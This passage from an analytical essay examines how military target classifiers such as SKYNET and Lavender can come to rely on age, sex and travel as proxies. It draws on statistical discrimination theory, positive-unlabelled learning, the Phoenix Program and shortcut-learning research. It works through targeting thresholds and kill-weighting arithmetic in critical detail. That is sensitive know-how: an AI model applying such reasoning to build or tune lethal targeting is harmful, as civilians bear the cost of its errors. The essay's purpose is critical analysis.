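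Grothoff and Porup reported broader objections from Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. He said that seven people were far too few to learn from, and that the results would be "completely bullshit" if the NSA had tested the model on the records it was trained on. The second objection is partly answered in the slides, which show that the analysts withheld each courier from training before testing. It is less clear whether they also withheld the random phones. The slides list 100,000 in training and 100,000 in testing, and if these were the same phones, the model had already been trained to classify them as innocent and the false alarm rates are too low.

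Grothoff and Porup pointed out that the couriers came from a known cluster, while everyone else was drawn at random. All seven couriers served the same leadership. The one hidden from the model may have resembled the other six because they worked together. If so, the test shows that the model could recognise another member of a group the agency already knew. Ball expected it to miss terrorists who differed from that group altogether.

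SKYNET is good evidence of movement becoming a proxy, but much weaker evidence about age and sex. Neither presentation lists age or sex as an input. Robbins mentioned "age of person", but as his own illustration of how a random forest works. A model could still pick up age or sex indirectly if men and women, or younger and older people, use their phones differently.

The slides also don't show that anyone died because of a score. Grothoff and Porup wrote of a "final kill list", but the analysts called their findings preliminary, and the second presentation includes a "human in the loop" who studies the travel reports. Robbins saw no evidence that the scores led to strikes, and argued that an agency would want to follow a courier to his boss rather than kill him. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says such tools were much more likely to be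 one source of intelligence among several. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was describing a type of intelligence, and his remark doesn't show what became of this model.

### What happens when everyone is the comparison group

The same problem can arise with any small set of known targets. In a hypothetical population, 1 per cent of people are fighters. Men of fighting age who regularly travel between towns make up 95 per cent of the fighters but only 5 per cent of the civilians. An engineer uses some known fighters as positive examples and a random sample of the whole population as negative ones.

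A rule that marks every travelling man of fighting age would catch 95 per cent of the fighters and wrongly mark 5 per cent of the civilians. That is a fairly good classifier by the usual measures, but it uses no information about whether anyone has fought, and about five in six of the people it marked would be civilians.

Suppose the engineer compares the fighters only with civilian men of the same ages who travel just as much. The rule becomes useless because it marks almost everyone in both groups. To do well, the model has to find another difference, such as visits to a weapons store. The fighters and the algorithm are the same in both cases, so sex, age and travel looked like signs of a fighter because of who else was in the data.

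In the first case, the model is right that a travelling man in that population is more likely to be a fighter than his grandmother is. But telling men from grandmothers is easy, and it doesn't help the model tell fighters from innocent men. Including the grandmothers in the sample makes the model look accurate, even though most of its mistakes fall on innocent men.

A classifier can have a low false alarm rate overall and a high one within a particular group. If a model wrongly marks 1 per cent of civilians as hostile, and all of them are among the 5 per cent who are travelling men, it marks one in five of those men. Likewise, if only one Pakistani phone in a hundred travelled like a courier's, and all of SKYNET's false alarms came from those phones, an overall rate of 0.18 per cent would mean a rate of 18 per cent among them. Nobody outside the NSA knows how the false alarms were distributed.

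The slides suggest that the comparison group mattered. The early method that averaged the couriers did reasonably well in initial experiments, but "much worse" when the comparison group was phones seen in Pakistan, never seen outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, and not belonging to the United States or its closest intelligence partners. The analysts don't say which phones they had used before, but those phones were presumably easier to tell from a courier's.

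Ecologists have a similar problem when they map where plants grow. Their millions of sightings come from volunteers, who tend to go to places that are easy to reach. Arens, van Tiel and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, explain that sightings become denser closer to roads, and that fewer than 7 per cent of the Earth's five-kilometre grid squares contain any record. If a model is trained to distinguish the sightings from random points on the map, it may learn to treat closeness to a road as a sign that orchids grow there. Ecologists can reduce this effect by choosing comparison points from places the volunteers also visited.

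Ecologists can check their models' predictions against complete surveys. Arens and colleagues trained their models on nearly 90 million plant sightings and tested them on about 53,000 plots where surveyors had listed every plant species, so any species not listed could be counted as absent. No army has an equivalent survey of a clandestine organisation against which to test a target classifier.

### When the known cases are not typical

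The positive examples can distort a model too. In positive and unlabelled learning, the method that Unit 8200's head of AI described in 2023, the unlabelled people include some undiscovered fighters. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where a control group of supposedly healthy people can include undiagnosed patients.

The simplest solution is to treat everyone without a label as a negative example, as the NSA did. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, call this the "most naive" assumption, but it can work surprisingly well. Applied to fighters, their mathematics is

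chance of being a known fighter = chance of being a fighter × chance that a fighter like this is known.

Each of these chances depends on a person's features. A model that treats the unlabelled people as civilians learns the chance on the left, but the army wants the first chance on the right. If the service has found, say, 20 per cent of every kind of fighter, every score is too low by the same factor. The ranking from most to least suspicious is still correct, and dividing the scores by 0.2 recovers the right probabilities.

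The ranking goes wrong when the service knows some kinds of fighter better than others. Suppose it has found 30 per cent of the fighters who are young men constantly on the move, but only 3 per cent of the older ones who stay at home. If a young traveller and an older man who stays at home each have a 10 per cent probability of being a fighter on all the evidence, the model will learn a score of 3 per cent for the young man and 0.3 per cent for the older one, a tenfold difference that comes entirely from where the service has looked.

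Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, write that most data of this kind suffer from selection bias, often because the known cases are easier to obtain or more obviously positive. They also found that allowing for the bias improves a classifier, even when nobody knows exactly how the cases were selected. But any correction needs some assumption about which cases are missing, and an intelligence service has little way of checking its assumptions about fighters it has never found.

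### The people Lavender learned from

Officers told Abraham for +972 Magazine that Lavender learned from data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people for the same features to score them from 1 to 100.

The known members were probably not typical. Before the war, the army used the term "human target" only for senior operatives, whom officers investigated one at a time. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it extended the term to everyone in Hamas's military wing. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked the junior operatives and did not know who they were. If so, the army was searching for ordinary foot soldiers using a model trained largely on people who had attracted its attention for other reasons.

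The system may have worked well for more distinctive roles. In his 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre said it had helped identify Hamas missile squad commanders during the fighting of May 2021. A missile squad commander presumably has contacts and habits that few civilians share, whereas a junior infantryman living at home with his parents may have much less to distinguish him from his neighbours, apart from being a young man.

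Nearly all the positive examples from the military wings were probably men. Abraham's sources said that the army believed the wings had no women, which is why officers checked that a target was male. Sex and age would therefore have predicted the labels very well if the developers compared these men with a cross-section of Gaza, but nobody has disclosed whom they used for comparison. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which drew on the same six officers, noted that their accounts gave no details of the training data. One of Abraham's sources said that Lavender had marked some minors, and that being over 17 was normal for an operative but "not a condition". This suggests that there was no fixed age limit, but doesn't show how much weight age had.

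### Who counted as an operative

A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. He worried that training on their communications would lead the system to select more civilians when the army applied it to the general population.

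Mislabelling rescue workers as operatives skews a model more than mislabelling people at random, because random errors partly cancel out while rescue workers share patterns of behaviour. They might call the police often, take calls at all hours and hurry towards places that have just been bombed. A model trained on enough rescue workers labelled "operative" will learn to treat these patterns as signs of an operative, and will then flag other people who do similar work.

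Abraham's sources reported mistakes of this sort. They said Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, and relatives of militants, because they communicated in ways similar to militants. It also flagged people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. Better training labels would not have fixed the name and phone errors, because data about one person had been attributed to another.

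In the West Bank, the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups" and detained people for belonging to such groups. Human Rights Watch (2024) raises the possibility that the military used similarly broad definitions to train targeting tools, which would bias the tools in the same direction. There is no public evidence that it did so for Lavender, but the bans show that an official label can have little to do with fighting.

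### A moving threshold and a list of 37,000

B. said that Lavender had marked 37,000 people "at its peak", but that the number changed all the time with "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". On days when officers ran out of targets, he said, they attacked people at a lower threshold. At other times, he said, the army defined an operative more broadly, and the machine began to flag civil defence workers and police officers. A lower threshold lets in people who resemble fighters less closely, while a broader definition changes who the army counts as a fighter. Emelie Andersin, writing for the Lieber Institute, argues that expanding the category undermines the legal distinction between fighters and civilians.

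About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They reportedly found it 90 per cent accurate, and the army approved its widespread use on that basis. Because the sample included only people Lavender had selected, the figure is an estimate of precision. A few hundred cases are enough to measure precision to within three or four percentage points, but the estimate applies only to the threshold and definition in use that week, and both changed.

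It also matters what the staff were checking. Abraham writes in one place that they measured whether people had an "affiliation with Hamas", and in another that the 10 per cent who failed were not in its military wing. These are different tests, and the size of the list is a reason to suspect that the staff checked only for affiliation. According to the Guardian, American and Israeli estimates before the war put the military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. Ninety per cent of the 37,000 people on the list would be 33,300, which is more than the highest estimate.

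Islamic Jihad's fighters could account for the difference, and the estimates may have been too low. Even then, Lavender would have had to identify nearly every fighter in Gaza, including thousands of junior fighters whom Israel had never tracked. It seems more likely that many of the people counted as correct were affiliated with Hamas in some wider sense, or that accuracy was below 90 per cent when the list was longest.

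Some of the officers defended the system. B. said it had "proven itself" and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. In earlier wars, according to the Guardian's sources, officers discussed each proposed target and a legal adviser then signed off on the decision. B.'s preference is reasonable only if that process is not an option. Another of Abraham's sources acknowledged the trade-off more openly, saying there was no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army had to accept the machine's margin of error and the civilian deaths that came with it.

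### The Israeli military's denial

The military rejects this account in a statement published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026 (IDF, 2024). It says media reports about Lavender and Habsora, a related tool for buildings and other objects, rely on unidentified sources. It calls two claims in those reports "completely false": that the tools use artificial intelligence to select targets autonomously, and that the military uses them to strike targets in violation of international law.

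The IDF describes Lavender as "a general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about operatives in Gaza's terrorist organisations. It says that it regularly updates the database and verifies the data. It also says that the database is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and that analysts may not identify someone as a target solely because he is in it. According to the IDF, Lavender does not generate strike orders or produce intelligence that analysts could not otherwise obtain, but it helps them work more precisely and make fewer errors.

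According to the statement, a trained analyst must identify the target under procedures that follow the legal definitions, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. A separate operational commander then decides whether to strike. The statement also says that the military must assess the expected military advantage and harm to civilians for each strike individually, and may not approve strikes by category. The IDF says it needs such tools because Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and tries to conceal them among civilians.

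Much of the IDF's longer statement concerns what officers may do with Lavender's output, and the six officers' testimony could be true even if all these rules existed on paper. The description of Lavender as a database contradicts the testimony more directly, though a database can also store scores that a model has produced. The IDF does not repeat its earlier denial that it has any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It also does not say whether any of the intelligence in the database comes from a trained model, or how its analysts decided who belonged in the database as an operative.

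## Why group averages outweigh weak evidence about a person

Suppose a target classifier's training labels are correct, the people in its data mirror the population, and it has learned exactly how common fighters are among men and women of every age. It would still score most people mainly by age and sex if the other evidence about them was weak. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1970s, mostly in hiring, and call it statistical discrimination. It requires no dislike of the group. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, describe it as using easily observed characteristics as a proxy for hidden ones that matter to the decision, and they mention law enforcement officers among the people who do it.

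### A weighted average

Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, imagined an employer who cannot see how skilled an applicant is, but knows the applicant's group and test score. The score equals the applicant's true skill plus a random error. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out the employer's best estimate, which amounts to

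estimated skill = r × own score + (1 − r) × group average.

The weight r is the test's reliability, which is the variance of true skill divided by the variance of the scores. With no random error, the two variances are equal, r is 1, and the group average has no effect on the estimate. As the test gets noisier, r falls towards 0 and the estimate moves towards the group average, whatever the applicant scored.

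Take two applicants who both score 80, one from a group that averages 50 and one from a group that averages 60. If r is 0.9, the employer estimates their skill at 77 and 78, and the group hardly matters. If r is 0.2, the estimates are 56 and 64, so two people with the same score are rated eight points apart, which is most of the ten-point gap between their groups. The employer has still reasoned correctly, because a very high score on a noisy test is often luck.

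Pay records offer some support for the model. *Discrimination and learning*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Williams, 2015), summarises a study by Altonji and Pierret of young Americans who had taken an aptitude test whose results their employers had not seen. The scores had almost no bearing on pay at first, but mattered more as the workers gained experience, while schooling mattered less. We would expect this if employers relied on schooling, which they could easily observe, until they knew the person. Race did not follow this pattern, because the pay gap between comparable black and white workers was close to zero at the start of their careers and widened later. This suggests that employers made little use of race as a predictor when hiring. One interpretation is that they were obeying the law, which would mean that a rule can stop people from using a group average that might improve their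 guesses.

### A town with 1,000 fighters

A person either is or isn't a fighter, so the arithmetic uses odds, but group averages and individual evidence trade off in the same way. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 1,000 are fighters. Of these, 980 are among the town's 25,000 men aged 16 to 45, and the other 20 are among the 75,000 women, children and older men. If we know nothing else about them, a man aged 16 to 45 has a 3.9 per cent chance of being a fighter, and anyone else has about a 0.03 per cent chance.

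Cameras sometimes pick up a person carrying what looks like a weapon. Suppose they do so for 60 per cent of fighters, but also for 30 per cent of civilians, who carry hoes and lengths of pipe. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence for a fighter ÷ chance of it for a civilian).

The sighting therefore doubles the odds that someone is a fighter. Age and sex matter much more, because the odds for a man in the age band are about 150 times the odds for anyone else. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the effect of much stronger evidence, film of a person launching a rocket. Analysts have such film of 10 per cent of fighters, and wrongly believe they have it of one civilian in 100,000.

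| Chance of being a fighter | Nothing else known | No weapon-like sighting | Weapon-like sighting | Film of a rocket launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 16 to 45 | 3.9% | 2.3% | 7.5% | 99.8% |
| Everyone else | 0.03% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 73% |

A man never seen with an apparent weapon is still over 40 times as likely to be a fighter as a woman who appeared to be carrying one. She would need eight independent sightings to rank above a man about whom nothing is known, and repeated sightings of a woman who carries the same hoe every day aren't independent. A classifier that calculates these chances perfectly will therefore rank people first by age and sex, and only then by what they were carrying. Yet 96 of every 100 men in the age band are civilians. Even the men who appeared to be carrying a weapon include 7,206 civilians and only 588 fighters.

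The 150-fold difference overstates the case against the men, because it compares them with people who are hardly ever fighters. Compared with the town as a whole, where 1 per cent are fighters, being a man in the age band raises the odds about fourfold, while being anyone else divides them by nearly 38. Age and sex are therefore much stronger evidence that someone is not a fighter than that someone is. The classifier could look accurate across the whole town and still have only the weak sighting to tell one man in the age band from another.

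With the film as evidence, almost any man would be judged a fighter, and probably anyone else would too, just as a high r lets a test score override the group average. Age and sex dominate in the other columns because the evidence there is weak. Training can also push a model towards shortcuts, which are features that are easy to learn but unreliable elsewhere. In this town, though, all the weight given to age and sex is justified.

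### Poorer evidence about some people

Evidence can also be less reliable for one group than for another. Phelps's assumptions made the test more reliable for black applicants than for white ones. Aigner and Cain thought the reverse more plausible, because the SAT, a college entrance test, had predicted black students' grades less reliably. An employer who knows this adjusts black applicants' scores further towards their group's average, and so underrates able applicants and overrates weak ones.

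If the two groups are equally skilled, these errors cancel out and both earn the same average pay. Aigner and Cain therefore denied that Phelps had described economic discrimination. But the errors stop cancelling if employers dislike risk and pay less for workers they are unsure about, or if they hire only applicants above a cut-off. In Aigner and Cain's extreme example, an employer hires only people whose estimated skill is above average, using a test that is perfect for white applicants and worthless for black ones. The employer hires half of the white applicants and none of the black applicants, although the two groups are equally skilled.

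A target list also has a cut-off. Suppose the men in the example town live in two districts with the same share of fighters, and only one district has cameras. In that district, a man's chance of being a fighter is 7.5 per cent if a camera has caught him with something and 2.3 per cent if not. In the other district, every man's chance is 3.9 per cent. An army that lists everyone above 5 per cent will list no men from the district without cameras. If it lowers the cut-off to 3 per cent, it will list every man there but still leave out more than two-thirds of the men in the district with cameras. Lowering the cut-off, as officers reportedly did with Lavender, can add a whole group to the list at once if the evidence is too weak to tell its members apart.

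In hiring, poor evidence has a more predictable effect. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022) proved in *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness* that if two groups are equally skilled but employers can learn less about one of them, no employer will pay that group more on average and some will pay it less. The proof assumes that workers receive the value an employer gains from placing them well. People on a target list receive no such value, so poor evidence may protect or condemn them, depending on the threshold.

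### When the average is wrong

The group averages discussed so far have all been accurate. Aigner and Cain doubted that employers would keep believing in a difference that did not exist. They argued that a firm that overpaid white workers would lose business to one with better judgement, unless every firm made the same mistake. Other economists have since allowed for lasting errors. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) summarises a 2019 model by Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg in which evaluators judge a person one after another, each seeing the previous evaluator's report. The evaluators can be wrong about a group's average ability, or about what the other evaluators believe.

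An army could make the first kind of error by thinking that 10 per cent of the town's men aged 16 to 45 are fighters, when the true figure is 3.9 per cent. It would then estimate an 18 per cent chance that a man seen with what looks like a weapon is a fighter, instead of 7.5 per cent. The men's ranking would stay the same, but more of them would pass any fixed threshold. If the army had film of the man launching a rocket, the same false belief would raise his score by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Phelps's formula multiplies an error in the group average by 1 − r, so false beliefs distort the estimate most when evidence about the individual is weakest.

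The second kind of error could occur when analysts pass files to each other. One analyst marks someone as suspicious, partly because he is a 25-year-old man. A colleague who doesn't know this treats the mark as new evidence and counts his age and sex again, which would raise his estimated chance of being a fighter from 3.9 to about 14 per cent.

Competition does little to correct such errors in war. An army that attacks the wrong people wastes weapons and makes enemies, and it may eventually lose the war as a result, but no rival army with better estimates takes over its work. Its commanders may also conclude that an insurgency is growing because they attacked too few people.

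### Beliefs that make themselves true

Phelps took the difference between groups as given. In 1973 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether employers' beliefs could create such a difference. Coate and Loury developed the idea in 1993 in a model that Williams explains step by step. In the model, workers decide whether to pay for training. Employers cannot see who has trained, so they rely on a test and their beliefs about the worker's group.

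In a simplified version with invented numbers, two identical groups each contain 10 per cent who would train in any case, 70 per cent who would train if it improved their chances of promotion, and 20 per cent who never would. The test is passed by 90 per cent of trained workers and 30 per cent of untrained ones. Employers promote anyone who seems more likely than not to have trained.

If employers believe that 80 per cent of a group have trained, they estimate a 92 per cent chance that a member who passes the test has trained, and they promote everyone who passes. Training then raises a worker's chance of promotion from 30 to 90 per cent, and 80 per cent of the group train. If employers believe that only 10 per cent of the other group have trained, they estimate a 25 per cent chance that a member who passes has trained, and they promote nobody. Training then doesn't improve a worker's chance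 of promotion, so only the 10 per cent who would have trained anyway do so. Employers' beliefs about both groups turn out to be true, although the groups started out identical.

The belief is self-fulfilling because workers' gain from training depends on how much it raises their chance of promotion. When employers stop responding to what individuals do, training no longer raises that chance. A civilian deciding whether to join an armed group faces a similar calculation. Staying out keeps him safer if the army attacks fighters and spares civilians, but if it attacks men of his age regardless, he gains little by staying out and might as well join a group that can hide or arm him. More young men would then become fighters, as the army had believed they were.

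### Whether staying out keeps people safe

Many scholars assumed that rebels run greater risks than civilians, and so found it puzzling that anyone rebels. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007) tested this assumption in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?* They argued that armies which cannot identify rebels may rely instead on "group profiles" such as ethnicity, locality, sex or age, and that staying out may then be deadlier than joining. A Greek villager recalled a German raid that caught exactly the men who had no links to the partisans. These men had stayed at home because they thought they had nothing to fear, while the others had been sleeping outside the village.

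The best numbers come from the Argolid, a region of southern Greece where communist-led rebels fought German troops and a local militia in 1943 and 1944. Kalyvas and Kocher estimate that the two sides together killed 4.8 per cent of civilian men of military age. About 4.3 per cent of the local fighters died in action. The two rates are roughly equal, and because only 34 fighters died, the small difference could easily be due to chance.

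In the Argolid, the Germans and the militia killed 2.35 per cent of the civilian men, while 4 per cent of the local rebels died in action, so a man who feared only the occupiers was safer as a civilian. The overall risk to civilian men was about as high as the risk to rebels only because the rebels killed another 2.47 per cent of the civilian men. The case shows that staying out of a war may not keep a man safe, but it doesn't show that an army's use of profiles is enough to make joining the safer choice.

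Kalyvas and Kocher also studied the Phoenix Program, through which the United States and South Vietnam compiled a list of suspected Vietcong agents to capture or kill. The violence was meant to be selective, based on evidence about named people. From January 1971, the database classed suspects as "confirmed" if at least three independent sources or one irrefutable source had identified them, and as unconfirmed otherwise. Security forces killed 4.5 per cent of the confirmed suspects and 20 per cent of the unconfirmed ones. About 94 per cent of the confirmed suspects were still at large when the records ended, compared with 32 per cent of the unconfirmed ones.

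Kalyvas and Kocher think the most likely explanation is that most confirmed suspects were agents, with safe houses and escape routes, while many of the others were innocent people who were easy to find. They estimate that the programme killed or captured at least 38 innocent people for every real agent. This estimate is less reliable than the raw figures because it assumes that the two lists differed in their mix of innocents and agents by the same factor as in how many people the forces caught, which comes close to assuming that the people caught were the innocent ones. Kalyvas and Kocher also could not rule out that some suspects were confirmed only because they had survived long enough for evidence to build up.

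Age and sex mattered even in this programme. Using a statistical model, Kalyvas and Kocher estimated that an unconfirmed male suspect had a 22 per cent chance of being killed if he was aged 18 to 44, and a 9 per cent chance if he was younger or older. For women of military age, the chance was 6 per cent. They see signs of profiling in these figures. But men of military age were also more likely to escape altogether, and the database doesn't show how many died because they ran or fought back. Women were much more likely than men to be captured.

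Kalyvas and Kocher acknowledge that none of this measures recruitment. They cite interviews with women in El Salvador who joined the guerrillas mainly to survive, but they also note that civilians flee or side with the government when rebels are too weak to protect them. Studies of other wars disagree about whether indiscriminate violence strengthens a rebellion. Rebels may also turn away recruits they cannot arm or feed.

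Even where this effect exists, it would be limited. Suppose that attacks on young men in the example town drive 250 more of them to join the fighters, increasing the number of fighters by a quarter. The share of fighters among men aged 16 to 45 would rise from 3.9 to 4.9 per cent. The belief that young men are dangerous would be slightly truer than before, but more than 95 in 100 of them would still be civilians. An army that treats every young man as a fighter would therefore still hold a largely false belief, whereas employers in Coate and Loury's model end up with accurate ones.

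### Is it rational to use a true average?

There is a good case for using accurate averages. If the army in the example town can watch only 1,000 people, it will find about 39 fighters by choosing at random from men in the age band, but only about 10 by choosing at random from everyone. If it ignored age and sex, it would also suspect many more women, children and old men because of a poor sighting.

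Aigner and Cain had a more fundamental objection to the complaint that statistical discrimination is unfair. The economist Lester Thurow had defined statistical discrimination as judging a person by the average characteristics of a group instead of by the person's own. Aigner and Cain asked whether someone's age or test score was an "own" characteristic, or whether it too referred to everyone with that age or score. Their doubt was reasonable, since the weapon-like sighting is evidence about a man in the example town only because we know how often cameras make such sightings of fighters and civilians in general.

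But a probability doesn't settle what to do with it. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, give the rule for an employer who wants the best result on average: hire if the chance that the applicant is qualified is at least

cost of a bad hire ÷ (cost of a bad hire + benefit of a good one).

If a bad hire costs twice what a good one brings in, the chance of a good hire must be at least two-thirds. In an attack, the bad outcome is a dead civilian and the good one is a dead fighter. An army that gave the two equal weight would need at least a 50 per cent chance that the target was a fighter, far above the 7.5 per cent for a man seen with what looks like a weapon. To justify killing a man because of his age and sex alone, it would have to give a dead fighter more than 24 times the weight of a dead civilian. Applied to every man in the age band, this policy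 would kill 24,020 civilians and 980 fighters.

The same 3.9 per cent might easily justify a brief search at a checkpoint. Some armed groups weigh the harms of each kind of mistake very differently. Kalyvas and Kocher quote a slogan popular among some Vietnamese insurgents: "Better to kill mistakenly than release mistakenly."

The duty to judge people as individuals is a separate objection. It would still apply if an army gave little weight to civilian deaths, or if the group average were much higher. Aigner and Cain are right that all statistical evidence involves comparing a person with others, but under the law of war it also matters what the evidence is about. A man can keep his protection by not launching a rocket, but if an army attacks him for being 25, he can do nothing to keep it. Evidence about conduct still has to be strong enough, and after a vague sighting of a possible weapon,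 the chance that he is a civilian is better than nine in ten.

An army can often choose how much evidence it gathers about a person. It can follow a suspect for another week, send a second drone or wait for an informant, any of which may raise r. When it decides not to look further, the group average dominates partly because of that decision. Defenders of true averages may reply that an army has to work with the evidence it has. Onuchic describes a similar reading of Phelps, in which the learning process is biased but "such is the world", and points out that in some newer models the employer chooses the quality of the information.

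A model by Bartoš and colleagues, included in Onuchic's survey, also predicts whom people will examine most closely. Employers who reject most applicants study the promising group more closely, because a closer look is likely to change their minds only there, while employers who accept most applicants study the less promising group. An officer who approves nearly every name on a list is like an employer who accepts most applicants. He gains most from looking twice at people who don't resemble fighters, which fits the account of Lavender's users checking mainly that a target was male. A man who resembled a fighter would get the least scrutiny, although nearly all the mistakes would involve men like him.

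### Where the comparison with hiring fails

The models come from labour markets, and they don't fully explain even those. Lang and Lehmann, in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, found that no single theory could account for the main racial differences in both wages and employment. Group averages outweigh weak evidence about a person in any setting, but war lacks several things that limit the damage in hiring.

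An employer learns how good a new worker is by watching them work. Over the years, the employer relies less on the group average and can correct a bad first guess. Once someone has been killed, the only new evidence about them is what investigators find, and correcting a mistake can no longer help them.

Discrimination in a market can persist even when buyers have information about individual sellers. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (Che, Kim and Zhong, 2019) models a website where buyers rate sellers from two equally good groups, using the same formula for both. If buyers happen to favour well-rated sellers from one group, those sellers make more sales, and buyers identify the bad ones sooner. A good rating then becomes stronger evidence of quality in that group, which gives buyers a reason to keep favouring it. An army also gathers data mainly on the people it selects,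 but a strike doesn't produce a reliable rating of the person it kills.

Skilled workers usually want employers to recognise them, and may pay for a qualification to prove their skill, whereas fighters want to look like civilians and often have training and help in doing so. A sign that separates fighters from civilians this month may fail next month, because fighters learn to avoid it while civilians who don't know about it carry on as before. Fighters can stop carrying phones or change their routes much more easily than they can change their age or sex, so as the other signs lose value, an accurate classifier would give even more weight to age and sex.

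Hiring and targeting also differ in who bears the harm of a mistake. In Patty and Penn's formula, the employer bears the losses from its own bad hires, so it has a reason to set the threshold sensibly and look for better evidence. When an army kills a civilian, most of the harm falls on the dead man and his family. That harm affects the army's threshold only if commanders take it into account or someone makes them do so.

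## Why training favours the easiest feature

Unlike the imagined classifier in the example town, which weighted every piece of evidence correctly, a real model has to learn the weights from labelled examples. It usually learns the easiest evidence first and may then learn little from the rest. Age, sex and travel are easy to detect in most records, whereas signs that a particular person has fought tend to be rare, noisy or meaningful only in combination. Training can therefore produce a model that relies on demographic proxies even when its data contained better evidence.

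### What makes a feature a shortcut

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal definition. They divide a model's inputs into core features and spurious ones. A feature is spurious if both of these hold:

in training: chance of the label given core and spurious features ≠ chance given core features alone

in use: chance of the label given core and spurious features = chance given core features alone

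A spurious feature helps predict the label during training but not afterwards, and a model that relies on it has learned a shortcut. Suppose engineers train a model on phone records from a quiet period, when couriers travelled and few other people did. If the army uses the model after ordering civilians out of their homes, travel may no longer indicate anything, but the model will still give higher scores to people who travel. Features seldom lose all their predictive value, so in practice shortcuts are a matter of degree.

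Tanaka and his co-authors showed that a high test score can conceal a model's reliance on a shortcut. They trained a model to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so the researchers could stretch a problem's values without affecting either algorithm, as long as the order stayed the same. The model explained 85 per cent of the variation in results on the original test problems but only 23 per cent on the stretched ones, so part of its original score came from information that had no bearing on the outcome. A model limited to features that stretching cannot change explained 45 per cent on both.

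*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argued that many failures of machine learning were symptoms of this one problem. In its simplest example, a neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use position instead of shape, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but could only guess once the researchers changed the positions.

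An ordinary test could not reveal this, because position predicted the answer just as well in the test pictures as in the training pictures. SKYNET's test on a hidden courier may have had the same weakness, because all seven couriers served the same leadership.

### Birds, hair and hospitals

In the best-known experiment on shortcuts, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The background matched the bird in most training pictures, and only 56 of the 4,795 showed a waterbird on land. A standard network classified 97.3 per cent of the test pictures correctly, but only 60.0 per cent of those with its worst combination of bird and background.

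Sagawa and colleagues also ran a test in which the shortcut was a person's sex. The network had to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Of the 162,770 training photographs, 1,387 showed blond men. The network was right 94.8 per cent of the time overall, but 41.1 per cent of the time in the group where it did worst. The task did not require the network to consider sex, but sex helped to predict the label. The nearest equivalent in targeting would be a training set with very few civilian men who live as the known fighters do.

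These networks did more than learn the shortcut. After brief training, the bird network averaged 93.8 per cent accuracy but scored 6.7 per cent in its worst group, so it was relying almost entirely on the background. Longer training raised the worst group to 60.0 per cent. The network then classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but still failed on many new pictures of the same kind. It seems to have learned something about birds and memorised many of the exceptions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, describes this as a particular risk for very large models, which have enough capacity to memorise examples that do not fit the shortcut.

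Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test whether a network trained to detect pneumonia at some hospitals would work at others (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*). Geirhos and colleagues recount that it did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The network had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could make fairly good predictions without learning much about pneumonia. A target classifier could similarly rely on which office compiled a record, if one office files reports mainly on suspects.

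### How the easy feature leaves little to learn

In an invented example, a training set has 100 fighters, 98 of them young men, and 100 civilians, two of them young men. Every fighter has visited a certain weapons store and no civilian has. Sex and age are columns in the data, but the model has to infer the visits from thousands of location records.

At the start the model gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of being a fighter, so its error for each fighter is 0.5. In logistic regression, a common kind of model, each training step changes a feature's weight in proportion to the sum of the errors for people who have that feature. If the model could already recognise a visit to the weapons store, the push towards using that feature would be 100 × 0.5 = 50. The push towards using age and sex is almost as large, at 48, and it can take effect at once.

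Once the model has learned about age and sex, it gives young men a 98 per cent chance and everyone else 2 per cent. The error is now 0.02 for each of the 98 young fighters and 0.98 for the other two. The push towards the weapons store has fallen to

98 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.98 = 3.92,

about a thirteenth of what it was. Half of it comes from the two fighters who are not young men. Without such exceptions it would shrink towards zero. Training on the harder feature slows down, and if the engineers stop when the error has almost ceased to fall, the model may never learn that the weapons store separates the two groups perfectly.

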